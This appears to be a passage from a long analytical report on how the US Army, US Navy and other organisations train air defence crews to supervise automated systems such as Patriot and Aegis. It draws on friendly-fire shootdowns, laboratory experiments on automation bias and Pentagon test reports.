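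An Israeli recruit trained for four months to become a junior control assistant, who could watch in the control van under supervision. After four months to a year in that role and another two-month course, the recruit became a senior assistant. The best of these sergeants took seven months of officer courses and returned to their units as junior control officers, who did not serve on crews that answered real alerts. They could join an alert crew, which consisted of three officers, after a year of mostly simulator-based training and a two-month tactics course. Tactical directors came from these crews and trained for six more weeks.

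Israeli operators trained only to fight the air battle, while maintenance filled much of the American assistants' course. Israeli crew members also had to keep passing practical exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

The gap was much smaller for assistants. An Israeli could become a senior assistant in ten months, about a month more than an American needed. But everyone in an Israeli van on alert had at least 31 months of preparation, while an American van could have an officer with eight months and an assistant with nine. The Israeli minimum includes a three-month basic course for officers, which presumably covered general military subjects, but it would still be 28 months without that course.

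Air traffic controllers had to pass aptitude tests before they began. At the Federal Aviation Administration's academy in Oklahoma City, each student had roughly two instructors, one coaching while the other checked particular skills. The trainees then worked as apprentices at a control centre until they had passed performance tests and a mentor judged them ready. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship, though experienced ones finished faster.

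According to figures from Hawley and colleagues, the Israelis and the aviation authorities both thought supervising automated systems needed more than three times as much preparation as the US Army gave a control officer. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either had found the right length of training. The figures do not include error rates, so they cannot show that the extra time prevented any mistakes.

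The Army could not simply have copied the controllers' apprenticeship either. An apprentice controller handles real aircraft on every shift and soon sees whether a decision was good. A Patriot crew may go for years without seeing an enemy missile, so extra months in a unit add useful experience only if the crew trains on a simulator with a good coach.

### The Vincennes and the Navy's training research

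The Navy had to rethink its own training after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, killing nearly 300 people. The Vincennes used Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles that can defend a group of ships. Navy cruisers and destroyers carry it.

The crew of the Vincennes had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

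The mistake was nearly the reverse of the one in the Tornado case. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. This crew should have trusted the computer more. A course that only made crews more suspicious of their screens could therefore have prevented one of these accidents and made the other more likely.

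After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy spent more than ten years researching how to train Aegis crews. According to Hawley and colleagues, this research led to two conclusions that also applied to Patriot. Crews needed practice in making decisions that routine drills did not cover. Ships also had to train their crews as teams, since competent individuals do not automatically make a competent crew.

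Hawley and colleagues also adapted a method for designing such training from 1998 work by the psychologist Janis Cannon-Bowers and three co-authors. The designer lists the skills the job requires and turns them into learning objectives. For each objective, the designer writes a scenario event that forces the trainee to use the skill, decides in advance how to measure the response, and uses the result to explain what went wrong. A scenario that taught a Patriot crew to suspect a broken IFF, for example, would need a friendly aircraft that did not answer. The instructor would need to record whether the crew looked for other evidence about the track, and discuss the result with them straight afterwards.

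The Navy had been studying the weakness of drills for years when the Army sent its Patriot crews to Iraq, which makes the Army's reliance on drills harder to excuse. But Hawley and colleagues give no figures on whether Navy crews made fewer mistakes afterward, so the research is better evidence of what specialists recommended than of what worked.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

Patriot and Aegis can each find, track, identify and fire on a target without human action, though a person can still stop the engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy used them in opposite ways, and that this affected how likely crews were to trust the computer too much.

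For the Army, they cite drill-based training, Patriot's reputation from the 1991 war, and 2002 guidance that made automatic engagement the system's default mode. The Navy preferred people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors, officers and enlisted, took part in identifying each radar track, and they could do it by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might well be faulty and told sailors that their training would never end.

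The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado needed exactly that warning about IFF. But the manual also says that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Patriot crew had about a minute and received no reply, so the Navy's advice would have led them to the same conclusion. When there is more time, the manual advises getting as many other units as possible onto the contact, which an isolated battery could not do.

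The Navy manual is also weak evidence about the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues present that shootdown as a case in which people who had learned to be sceptical of a system still misread it, but the manual they quote came out three years later and might even reflect what the Navy learned from the shootdown.

Some of the contrast between the services may come from their equipment. An Aegis crew can switch on separate sets of rules for sending IFF challenges, identifying tracks, removing false tracks such as those caused by bad weather, alerting the crew to threats, and firing. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. People can stay involved in a decision more easily when the software lets them automate only part of it and when several people share the work.

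Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley says the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode, so this presumably refers to the Tornado. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the Army's preference for automatic operation did not directly cause the Tornado shot, but it could still have contributed by teaching crews to expect the computer to be right.

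### The USS Gettysburg

The Navy shot down one of its own aircraft a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both people in the jet that was shot down ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

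The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships and aircraft of the Truman's carrier strike group. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the group with drones and cruise missiles, sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts from the Navy's investigation that the first F/A-18 was misidentified on board the Gettysburg as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The published accounts do not make clear how much the computer and the crew each contributed to the error.

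The Gettysburg's crew had very poor information. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had several intermittent faults. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. People on the ship thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets the crew fired on had shown up as "unknown" rather than friendly.

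Crew members told investigators that the IFF had often failed during the deployment, but those on watch did not know it was failing that night. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to Air Force Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

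This is close to what happened with the Tornado. In both cases a friendly aircraft gave no usable sign of being friendly, and the crew took the lack of a sign as evidence about the aircraft when the cause was faulty equipment. The Navy had printed a warning about this 33 years earlier. Knowing that IFF can fail does not help a crew much unless they can also tell when it is failing.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts training first among the contributing factors. The cruiser Gettysburg and the rest of the group had trained together too little, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew had not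 helped plan that day's strike on the Houthis. A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that in their joint exercises they had just worked down a list, with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy's researchers had called for teams to train together. In this case, team training between ships was missing. The staff member's complaint about the list also resembles the US Army board's criticism of rote drills, but it concerns a whole group of ships and aircraft rather than a few people in a van.

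Investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, whom the Navy had removed from command in January 2025. They found that Hodges had a poor grasp of the situation, that the crew had been unable to help, and that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information on the ship. They also faulted people above and below him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

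The Navy treated training as only part of the problem. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet, according to The War Zone. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown and has started 15 training initiatives. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has continued to find reliability problems with the Aegis displays and with the radar on the Navy's cruisers.

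The Gettysburg case weakens the idea that the Navy's approach protects its crews from over-trust. The ship's captain had a full team and a tradition of human decision-making, but still fired on friendly aircraft, partly because people trusted equipment that was not working. The Navy's approach may still be better than the Army's, since one shootdown is weak evidence of how often Navy crews make this mistake.

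### Shootdowns in the 2026 war with Iran

Two more friendly-fire incidents occurred in the war that began in February 2026, but they may not be new evidence about air defence crews. In one, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the night of 1 March, US time, according to the US Central Command news release *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six people aboard survived. The cause was still under investigation when the release was published.

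Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter might have been responsible. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated this as fact. A later official list, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), attributes the losses to friendly fire, citing Central Command. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, the incident is not a case of a crew supervising an automated air defence system.

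The second incident looks like a mistake by a pilot or aircrew. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and its pilot survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. We can't yet learn anything useful from either incident about how air defence crews should train.

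### Differences that have nothing to do with training

The Navy's record is hard to compare with the Army's because Navy crews faced many more real attacks. Patriot crews in Iraq had nine real missiles to engage. By December 2024, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times in a little over a year, according to Air Force Times. A missile symbol on a Navy screen was therefore probably right more often than one on a Patriot screen in Iraq. Navy crews could have trusted their screens as readily as Patriot crews and still made fewer mistaken shots. A proper comparison would also need the number of friendly flights near the ships and how often each system falsely reported a missile.

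The crews also had different jobs. Patriot crews were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, while the crew of the Vincennes was fighting boats when the airliner took off. Air traffic controllers are not under attack and can usually call the pilot when they are unsure about an aircraft, but a Patriot crew that waits too long for an answer may die.

Selection also complicates the comparison. The aviation authorities test applicants before training them, and the Israelis choose their control officers from among their best sergeants. Even if these groups did make fewer mistakes, it might be because more able people were doing the work. Longer training also gives an organisation more time to remove weak trainees.

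Even the inquiries are hard to compare, because they used different standards. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado and had followed rules that allowed the shot. The Navy blamed the Gettysburg's captain most of all, and its investigators judged the captain against all the information on the ship. The findings could also reflect a real difference in how the crews behaved, but investigators will find less fault with a crew when they assess whether it followed the rules than when they assess how well it used what it could have known.

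### How analysts of autonomous weapons use the case

People who study autonomous weapons often cite the Patriot shootdowns because they are rare examples of a highly automated weapon killing the wrong people in combat. Paul Scharre, who had helped set Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 account and called the Army's experience vital for understanding the role of humans in such weapons. Kahn and colleagues use the shootdowns, alongside case studies of Tesla drivers and airline pilots, to show how an organisation can build automation bias into its work. They conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, and recommend that organisations revise their policies as the technology changes.

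The best-known lesson is that putting a person at the console does not guarantee human control. Hawley wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and Kahn and colleagues quote a very similar line. Analysts' agreement on this point is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of what they say about Patriot training, including the criticism of rote drills, reached the public through Hawley's team.

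Analysts disagree more about what to conclude. Hawley himself draws on two theories with different implications. One is the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident", which holds that unexpected combinations of failures are bound to happen in some complex systems. The other comes from research on "high-reliability organisations", which manage dangerous work with few accidents because their people stay alert to small signs of trouble. Hawley lists air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as examples, and says that Patriot units did not qualify in 2003 or in 2017.

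The first theory implies that better training can only make shootdowns rarer, while the second gives more reason to hope that an organisation can learn to avoid them. The Truman's deployment is a reason not to be too confident in the second. Within five months of the Gettysburg shootdown, the carrier lost two more F/A-18s. One rolled off the ship during a sharp turn after its brakes failed, and the other fell into the sea when the arresting gear broke during a landing. U.S. Fleet Forces Command listed poor maintenance and insufficient training among the causes of the landing accident.

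American policy has done little to clarify what a crew must be able to do. According to Hawley, by 2017 Patriot had been under a legal requirement for "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, similar to the Pentagon's more recent policy on autonomous weapons. Nobody had clearly defined the term, and Hawley thought the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used air defence systems. Officials would say they had met it even if they had little more than "a warm body" at the console.

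Hawley and colleagues had proposed a stricter definition in 2006, under which humans have positive control only if they decide whether to fire through conscious problem-solving rather than by uncritically accepting the system's recommendation. That would make training part of the requirement, because crews who cannot judge a track themselves can only guess or accept what the system recommends.

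## Laboratory experiments on training and trust in automation

The inquiries inferred that Patriot crews had stopped questioning the computer because their training never showed it making a mistake. Psychologists have tested ideas like this since the early 1990s, mostly by giving students a simulated aircraft or spacecraft to look after and arranging for the automation to fail. Their experiments support part of the inference. People often follow wrong automated advice that they could easily have checked, and they do so less after seeing the system fail. But there is little sign that long practice with a faultless system causes the problem, because people seem to trust such systems from the start.

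Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice an event because the machine did not report it, as when a crew overlooks a real missile that never appears on the screen. A commission error is acting on a machine's false report or bad recommendation. Both 2003 shootdowns began with a false report of a missile, so the evidence on commission errors is more relevant here, although the best-known experiment in the field is about omissions.

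### Steady reliability and missed failures

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. Participants tracked a moving target with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. If the computer failed to correct one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The experimenters had told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervision.

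In one group, the computer caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of the people and 9 of every 16 for the rest, and these rates never changed. For the other group, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Average reliability was the same in both groups, about 72%, but the group with the steady computer was much worse at catching the faults it missed, and the gap widened over two hours. People with the variable computer were soon catching more than 80% of the missed faults. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

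This differs somewhat from what the inquiries described, because nobody in the experiment used a system that was always right. A computer that missed almost half the faults made people as inattentive as one that missed an eighth of them, as long as it did so consistently. A simulator that never mislabels an aircraft is perfectly consistent, so the result may well extend to Patriot training, but the experiment did not test that.

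The effect also depends on how busy people are. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in the journal version of what appears to be the same experiment, reported that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whatever the pattern of reliability. A Patriot crew on a quiet night has little to do except watch, but may lose concentration for other reasons, such as boredom, which a session of ten-minute blocks would not reveal.

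### Following advice that the gauges contradict

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied both kinds of error in work for NASA. In *Automation*, she describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a similar simulation containing 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right, so they had no good reason to follow an instruction the gauges contradicted.

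Students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events the aid didn't announce, while students without an aid missed 0.2. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%.

People can therefore know that a machine makes mistakes, and even overestimate how many, and still follow its instructions. "Blind faith" may then be the wrong description of the Patriot crews, since a crew could have had a realistic opinion of the software and still fired on its false reports. Skitka also found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for spotting events followed more of its wrong instructions. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that crews' beliefs about whose job it is to identify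 a track could matter as much as their opinion of the computer.

Professionals make these errors too. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. The pilots did better with an accurate decision aid than with none, but worse when the aid was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A wrong aid did more harm when it recommended a response as well as identifying where the ice was. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found much the same in a 2007 study of command and control decisions. Patriot both identifies and recommends, since it labels a track and queues it for engagement.

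However, in their own experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias regardless of how much the aid did. An aid that only diagnosed faults misled people, and so did one that also carried out the repair once they agreed. The experiment did not include an aid that would act unless someone stopped it, as Patriot does in automatic mode.

### Warnings and first-hand experience

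Telling crews that Patriot makes mistakes may not achieve much if people follow bad advice from a machine they know to be fallible. Skitka tested several kinds of warning on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and a second group that they had to. They told a third group to check every instruction and explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction.

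The explanation helped students reject wrong instructions. Those who received it followed an average of 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 among students who had learned only that they could check. But 2.6 is still more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and the students who received the explanation missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. The order to check, the prompt on the screen and the presence of a second person made no reliable difference. The last result is discouraging for the Patriot, whose control van has two consoles, although the second student in the experiment also had multiplication problems to do.

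First-hand experience of a failure seems to work better. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students in Berlin supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test. They then worked with an aid that diagnosed faults for them, and they could check each diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid was imperfect and told them always to check it.

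For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had only been warned accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen the aid make a mistake. Seeing a single failure therefore cut commission errors from about 20% to 5%, beyond any effect of the warning. The numbers are small, so the true benefit could be much larger or smaller.

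The students who met an early failure trusted the aid less at first, but their trust recovered after about twenty correct diagnoses. The effect on their behaviour lasted longer. They went on checking 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% in the group that had not seen a failure. This is encouraging for training, because crews might keep the habit of checking even after they trust the system again. But the whole test took place in one day, and a Patriot crew would need the habit to last for months.

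The same experiment offers little support for the idea that faultless practice teaches people to stop checking. If it did, students should have made more errors after twenty correct diagnoses than after five. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, three of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones, compared with six of 22 after five. The difference could easily be chance, and twenty diagnoses are very few compared with months of drills. Still, Skitka's students also followed wrong instructions after only ten minutes of practice. The most likely explanation is that people already trust the system when they arrive, and that faultless training does harm by never challenging that trust. Under either explanation, the remedy is for instructors to let trainees see the system fail.

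Checking the readings also didn't always prevent the error. Of the eleven students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that would have exposed it. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In the F/A-18 case, a rule requiring crews to open the tab with the track's speed would have helped little if they opened it expecting to see a missile.

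*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects experts and novices, both individually and in teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That is true if preventing it means eliminating it, since two students who had already seen the aid fail still made errors. But reducing errors from nine to two would be valuable in a control van.

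### Whether practice on one failure helps with another

Instructors can only stage the failures they think of, so it matters whether practice with those failures also helps trainees handle others. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, on an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. They told all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it did fail during training, giving no alarm for two of ten faults. In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a false diagnosis.

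Practice with missed alarms helped students notice faults that the aid later missed. The first time the aid stayed silent in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures. The warned students learned quickly, and the groups were almost equal by the second missed alarm. But a Patriot crew may not be able to learn this way safely, because the system's first failure may kill somebody.

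The practice did not reduce commission errors. Overall, 74% of the students acted on the false diagnosis, with roughly equal proportions in the two groups. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the opposite pattern. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing.

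Failure practice can therefore reduce either kind of error, but only if trainees experience the matching kind of failure. A Patriot crew who had practised on missiles that the computer failed to detect might be no better prepared for a symbol showing a missile that did not exist. Bahner and colleagues recommend that trainees experience failures of every automated function. They also consider it good for people to be able to distrust one function without distrusting the whole system, which is close to the situation-specific trust that Hawley's team wanted.

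The results are more hopeful about new failures of a familiar function. Seeing one false diagnosis led the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment to check later diagnoses, whatever the fault. By analogy, a crew that had once fired on a false ballistic missile in a simulator might also look harder at an anti-radiation missile symbol, but they might not know what to look for. The battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had seen false tracks for weeks, which should have prepared it better than any staged failure, but the track that night did not resemble the earlier ones.

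### West Point cadets and automated advice

Recent work with military participants is less directly about training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

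The cadets were less likely than the public either to follow the algorithm too readily or to reject it without good reason. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and its responsible use, so this result is consistent with the idea that education improves judgement about automated advice. But people are not randomly assigned to West Point, and those who apply and get in differ from the public. The cadets also took the survey later, when they may have had more experience of AI. Kahn, who also worked on the Georgetown comparison of Patriot and Aegis, and the other researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was responsible.

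The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the reward was a bonus of 0.1% of the marks for a course. Its results are a reason to doubt that future officers are unusually gullible about computers, but they do not show how those officers would behave after months in a control van. The survey also did not compare cadets who had practised on failures with cadets who had not.

### The risk of too little trust

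Crews can also learn to trust automation too little. According to slides from a 2021 event at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, people who trust automation too much become complacent, and people who trust it too little ignore it or turn it off. The slides link this distrust to the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm that has often been false.

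In Skitka's first experiment, the automated aid gave wrong information or none at 12 of the 100 events, and it led students into errors they would not otherwise have made. Students with the aid still responded correctly to 89 events on average, compared with 84 for students without it. Anyone who ignored the aid altogether because of its mistakes would probably have done worse overall.

For Patriot, the balance between aircraft saved and missiles missed depends on the size of the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that practice on false symbols leads crews to hold fire on half of the false missiles they see, but also on 5% of the real ones. In Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft. Crews with this practice would on average have saved one of the aircraft and let through about half a missile. In an attack by 200 missiles with the same two false symbols, they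 would still save one aircraft but let through ten missiles. If those missiles carried chemical warheads, the harm would far outweigh the benefit of saving one aircraft.

The experiments give little indication of how large this effect would be. Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had seen a failure took no longer to deal with correct diagnoses, which suggests that extra checking can add little delay. But their students faced no countdown and no penalty for a few more clicks. In a missile attack, a correct decision may be useless if it comes ten seconds late.

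In their experiment, one false diagnosis was enough to change how people checked for the rest of the session, so trainees may not need much practice with failures. If crews respond the same way, instructors could stage failures sparingly and follow them with plenty of real threats, so that trainees do not come to expect a trick every time. None of these studies tested that schedule on an air defence crew.

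### How far a student's console is from a Patriot van

Most participants were students who earned course credit or up to €70. If they accepted a wrong diagnosis, they spent longer controlling a simulated spacecraft by hand. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was about to hit them. Such fear might make people check more carefully or fire sooner, and researchers cannot ethically find out which in a laboratory.

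The machines in the experiments also failed far more often than Patriot appeared to. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent at 12% of events, and the aid in Bahner and colleagues' test failed at three of 14. Even the higher error rate in the earlier worked example was only one friendly flight in 1,000 mistaken for a missile. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that almost never fail tend to underestimate the chance of an error. The laboratory results may therefore understate how much a Patriot crew would trust the screen.

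The gap looks smaller when failures are measured per engagement instead of per flight, because Patriot's 18% fratricide rate in Iraq is similar to the failure rates in the laboratory. But those engagements were spread over the whole force, so a crew might serve for years before seeing a first failure, whereas a student in the experiments saw several in an afternoon.

The students could also discover that the aid was wrong if they looked properly, because Skitka's gauges were always right and the spacecraft's readings were a mouse click away. Practice on failures might have made the isolated Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado want to check their missile symbol, but they would have had very little to check it against.

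## What later tests and crew interviews show

The laboratory experiments suggest that crews should see the system fail in training before they have to rely on it in war. After 2003 the Army took steps toward this by adding incidents like the two shootdowns to its training scenarios. It also changed Patriot's software and the way crews authorise a shot. In tests, though, Patriot units kept making the same kinds of mistake, and the Pentagon's testers found crews' training inadequate for all four software releases they tested between 2006 and 2017.

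### Changes to the system and the courses

In 2003 commanders kept launchers on standby to prevent mistaken launches, but one ambiguous order undid the precaution. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe. According to Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement while it is on. Hawley writes that it has the same effect as standby without the drawback, presumably because readying a launcher no longer fires it.

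If the tactical director in the F/A-18 case really meant only to prepare, Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the launch until someone checked again. It would have helped the Tornado less, because the crew that shot it down seems to have launched deliberately. In laboratory studies, people also followed wrong advice from aids that waited for their approval, so Weapon Safe still depends on the crew recognizing a bad recommendation.

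The Army also tried to move the decision to fire from the van to a new fire coordination centre in the battalion command post. It modelled the centre on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, where a larger team shares the work. Hawley took the change as an admission that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement by themselves. The Army still had to show that the centre could provide a better picture of the sky quickly enough to stop a ballistic missile.

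A bigger team alone would not have been enough to prevent either shootdown. The battery that hit the Tornado had no data link to its headquarters, and the command post in the F/A-18 case believed the same false track as its batteries. The centre would also have needed working links to every battery and sources of information besides Patriot radars. The centre does not seem to have taken over the decision to fire. Army researchers who studied crews about ten years later found that the control officer in the van typically still made that decision.

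The Army also changed the software, writing Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. Three releases later, with PDB-8, it was still working on false tracks and identification friend or foe (IFF), according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office.

In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right was perhaps the most important change. Instructors now encouraged trainees to question the system's classification of a track and showed them how to confirm or reject it. Doing this routinely would correct one of the clearest faults of the earlier training. However, Hawley described most of the changes as additions to the old courses, which had not become much longer.

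### The test of PDB-6

The Army tested the new PDB-6 software with soldiers from the summer of 2006 to early 2007. Hawley's team, which evaluated human performance in the test, became worried before it began. The test unit had spent most of a year learning the software and had completed its scheduled training, but individuals and crews did not reach the performance goals. The training put too little emphasis on the air battle, set inadequate standards, and gave crews poor feedback after exercises. In its 2006 report, Hawley's team had warned the Army about these same faults.

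Hawley wrote that during the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The conditions included lost network connections, tracks that the system dropped, and tracks that it matched wrongly between batteries. The fratricides were presumably simulated, since the live firings in the test were at target missiles. Hawley does not say how many fratricides there were or how many chances the crews had to commit one, so the rate cannot be compared with the two in eleven engagements in Iraq.

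It is also hard to tell how much of the problem was training. Hawley points out that when a poorly prepared unit does badly in a test, nobody can say whether the soldiers or the equipment were at fault. The planners made the cause even harder to identify by rewriting test events to avoid what the crews could not do. Hawley calls the result a "hollow test", a term borrowed from government auditors, because it takes place on schedule but the Army learns little about the system. The rewriting may also have hidden some errors, if the planners removed the events most likely to confuse a crew.

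The evidence that the software demanded too much of its operators is stronger, because Hawley is not its only source. The Army's own evaluation centre concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, its public summary for 2007, reaches the same conclusion about "some Patriot operations" and adds that the release increased some operators' workload. DOT&E does not mention fratricides there, but it reports that Patriot had become markedly better at working with other air defence systems since 2002.

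The test could not reproduce the circumstances of the F/A-18 shootdown very well. The Army had only one hardware-in-the-loop simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time and could not check whether errors in several batteries would again reinforce one another. The Army also had not yet made these simulators model IFF, which DOT&E had asked it to do, so crews in the most realistic simulation available could not properly practise handling the kind of equipment failure that had contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

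### Why nobody had to fix the training

When a test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to produce what the Army calls a "get well" plan before the equipment can go to units, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. There was no equivalent process for faults in training. The evaluator of PDB-6 judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from the command that runs the Army's schools or from the commands responsible for training in units. It could tell them about the problem, but they did not have to reply.

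Hawley says the team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release of PDB-6 on the promise that someone would deal with its problems later. The Army's request for the release mostly ignored the weaknesses in training and human performance. This is one participant's account of a dispute, but deferring problems this way would explain why testers kept finding the same fault.

### Four releases with the same weakness

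DOT&E publishes a short assessment of Patriot in its annual reports and puts the details in classified reports. Its public findings on crews changed little over a decade.

| Software release | Dates of operational test | DOT&E's finding on crews |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | Summer 2006 to early 2007 | Some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard |
| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | The system's complexity exceeded operators' capabilities and training |
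| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training was inadequate for complex engagements |
| PDB-8 | October 2016 to November 2017 | Training was still inadequate for complex engagements |

The computer also kept making serious mistakes. In ground tests of PDB-6.5 in late 2008, Patriot misclassified some targets, engaged some it should have left alone, and failed to engage others it should have shot at, according to DOT&E's 2009 report under the same title. These developmental tests of the equipment show that crews still needed to be able to catch the computer's errors, but not whether a trained crew would have caught these.

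The following spring the Army checked its written procedures for 102 critical Patriot tasks against the new software. Of the 84 it managed to test, it confirmed 19, made minor changes to 19, and had to rewrite 46. Some rewriting is normal when software changes, and many of the tasks may not have involved fighting the air battle. But if crews know Patriot mainly as a series of steps, a new release can make much of what they know obsolete. Crews who understand why the steps work should adapt more easily.

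After the operational test of PDB-6.5, DOT&E recommended that the Army improve training to provide the expertise the release required. The next test went no better, partly because the Army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. According to DOT&E, this left many inexperienced users and large differences in skill between soldiers. The test may therefore have made Patriot crews as a whole look worse than they were. But if the Army could fill deploying units only by taking experienced operators from other units, it had few of them.

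Patriot hit all five flight-test targets in the PDB-8 test, but DOT&E still judged the training inadequate. Hitting a target that everyone knows to be hostile requires much less judgement from a crew than identifying an ambiguous track. The flight tests also gave crews little practice in staying alert. By 2013 DOT&E was asking the Army to launch targets unannounced, at any point within a long window, and in 2017 the Army still had not satisfied the request.

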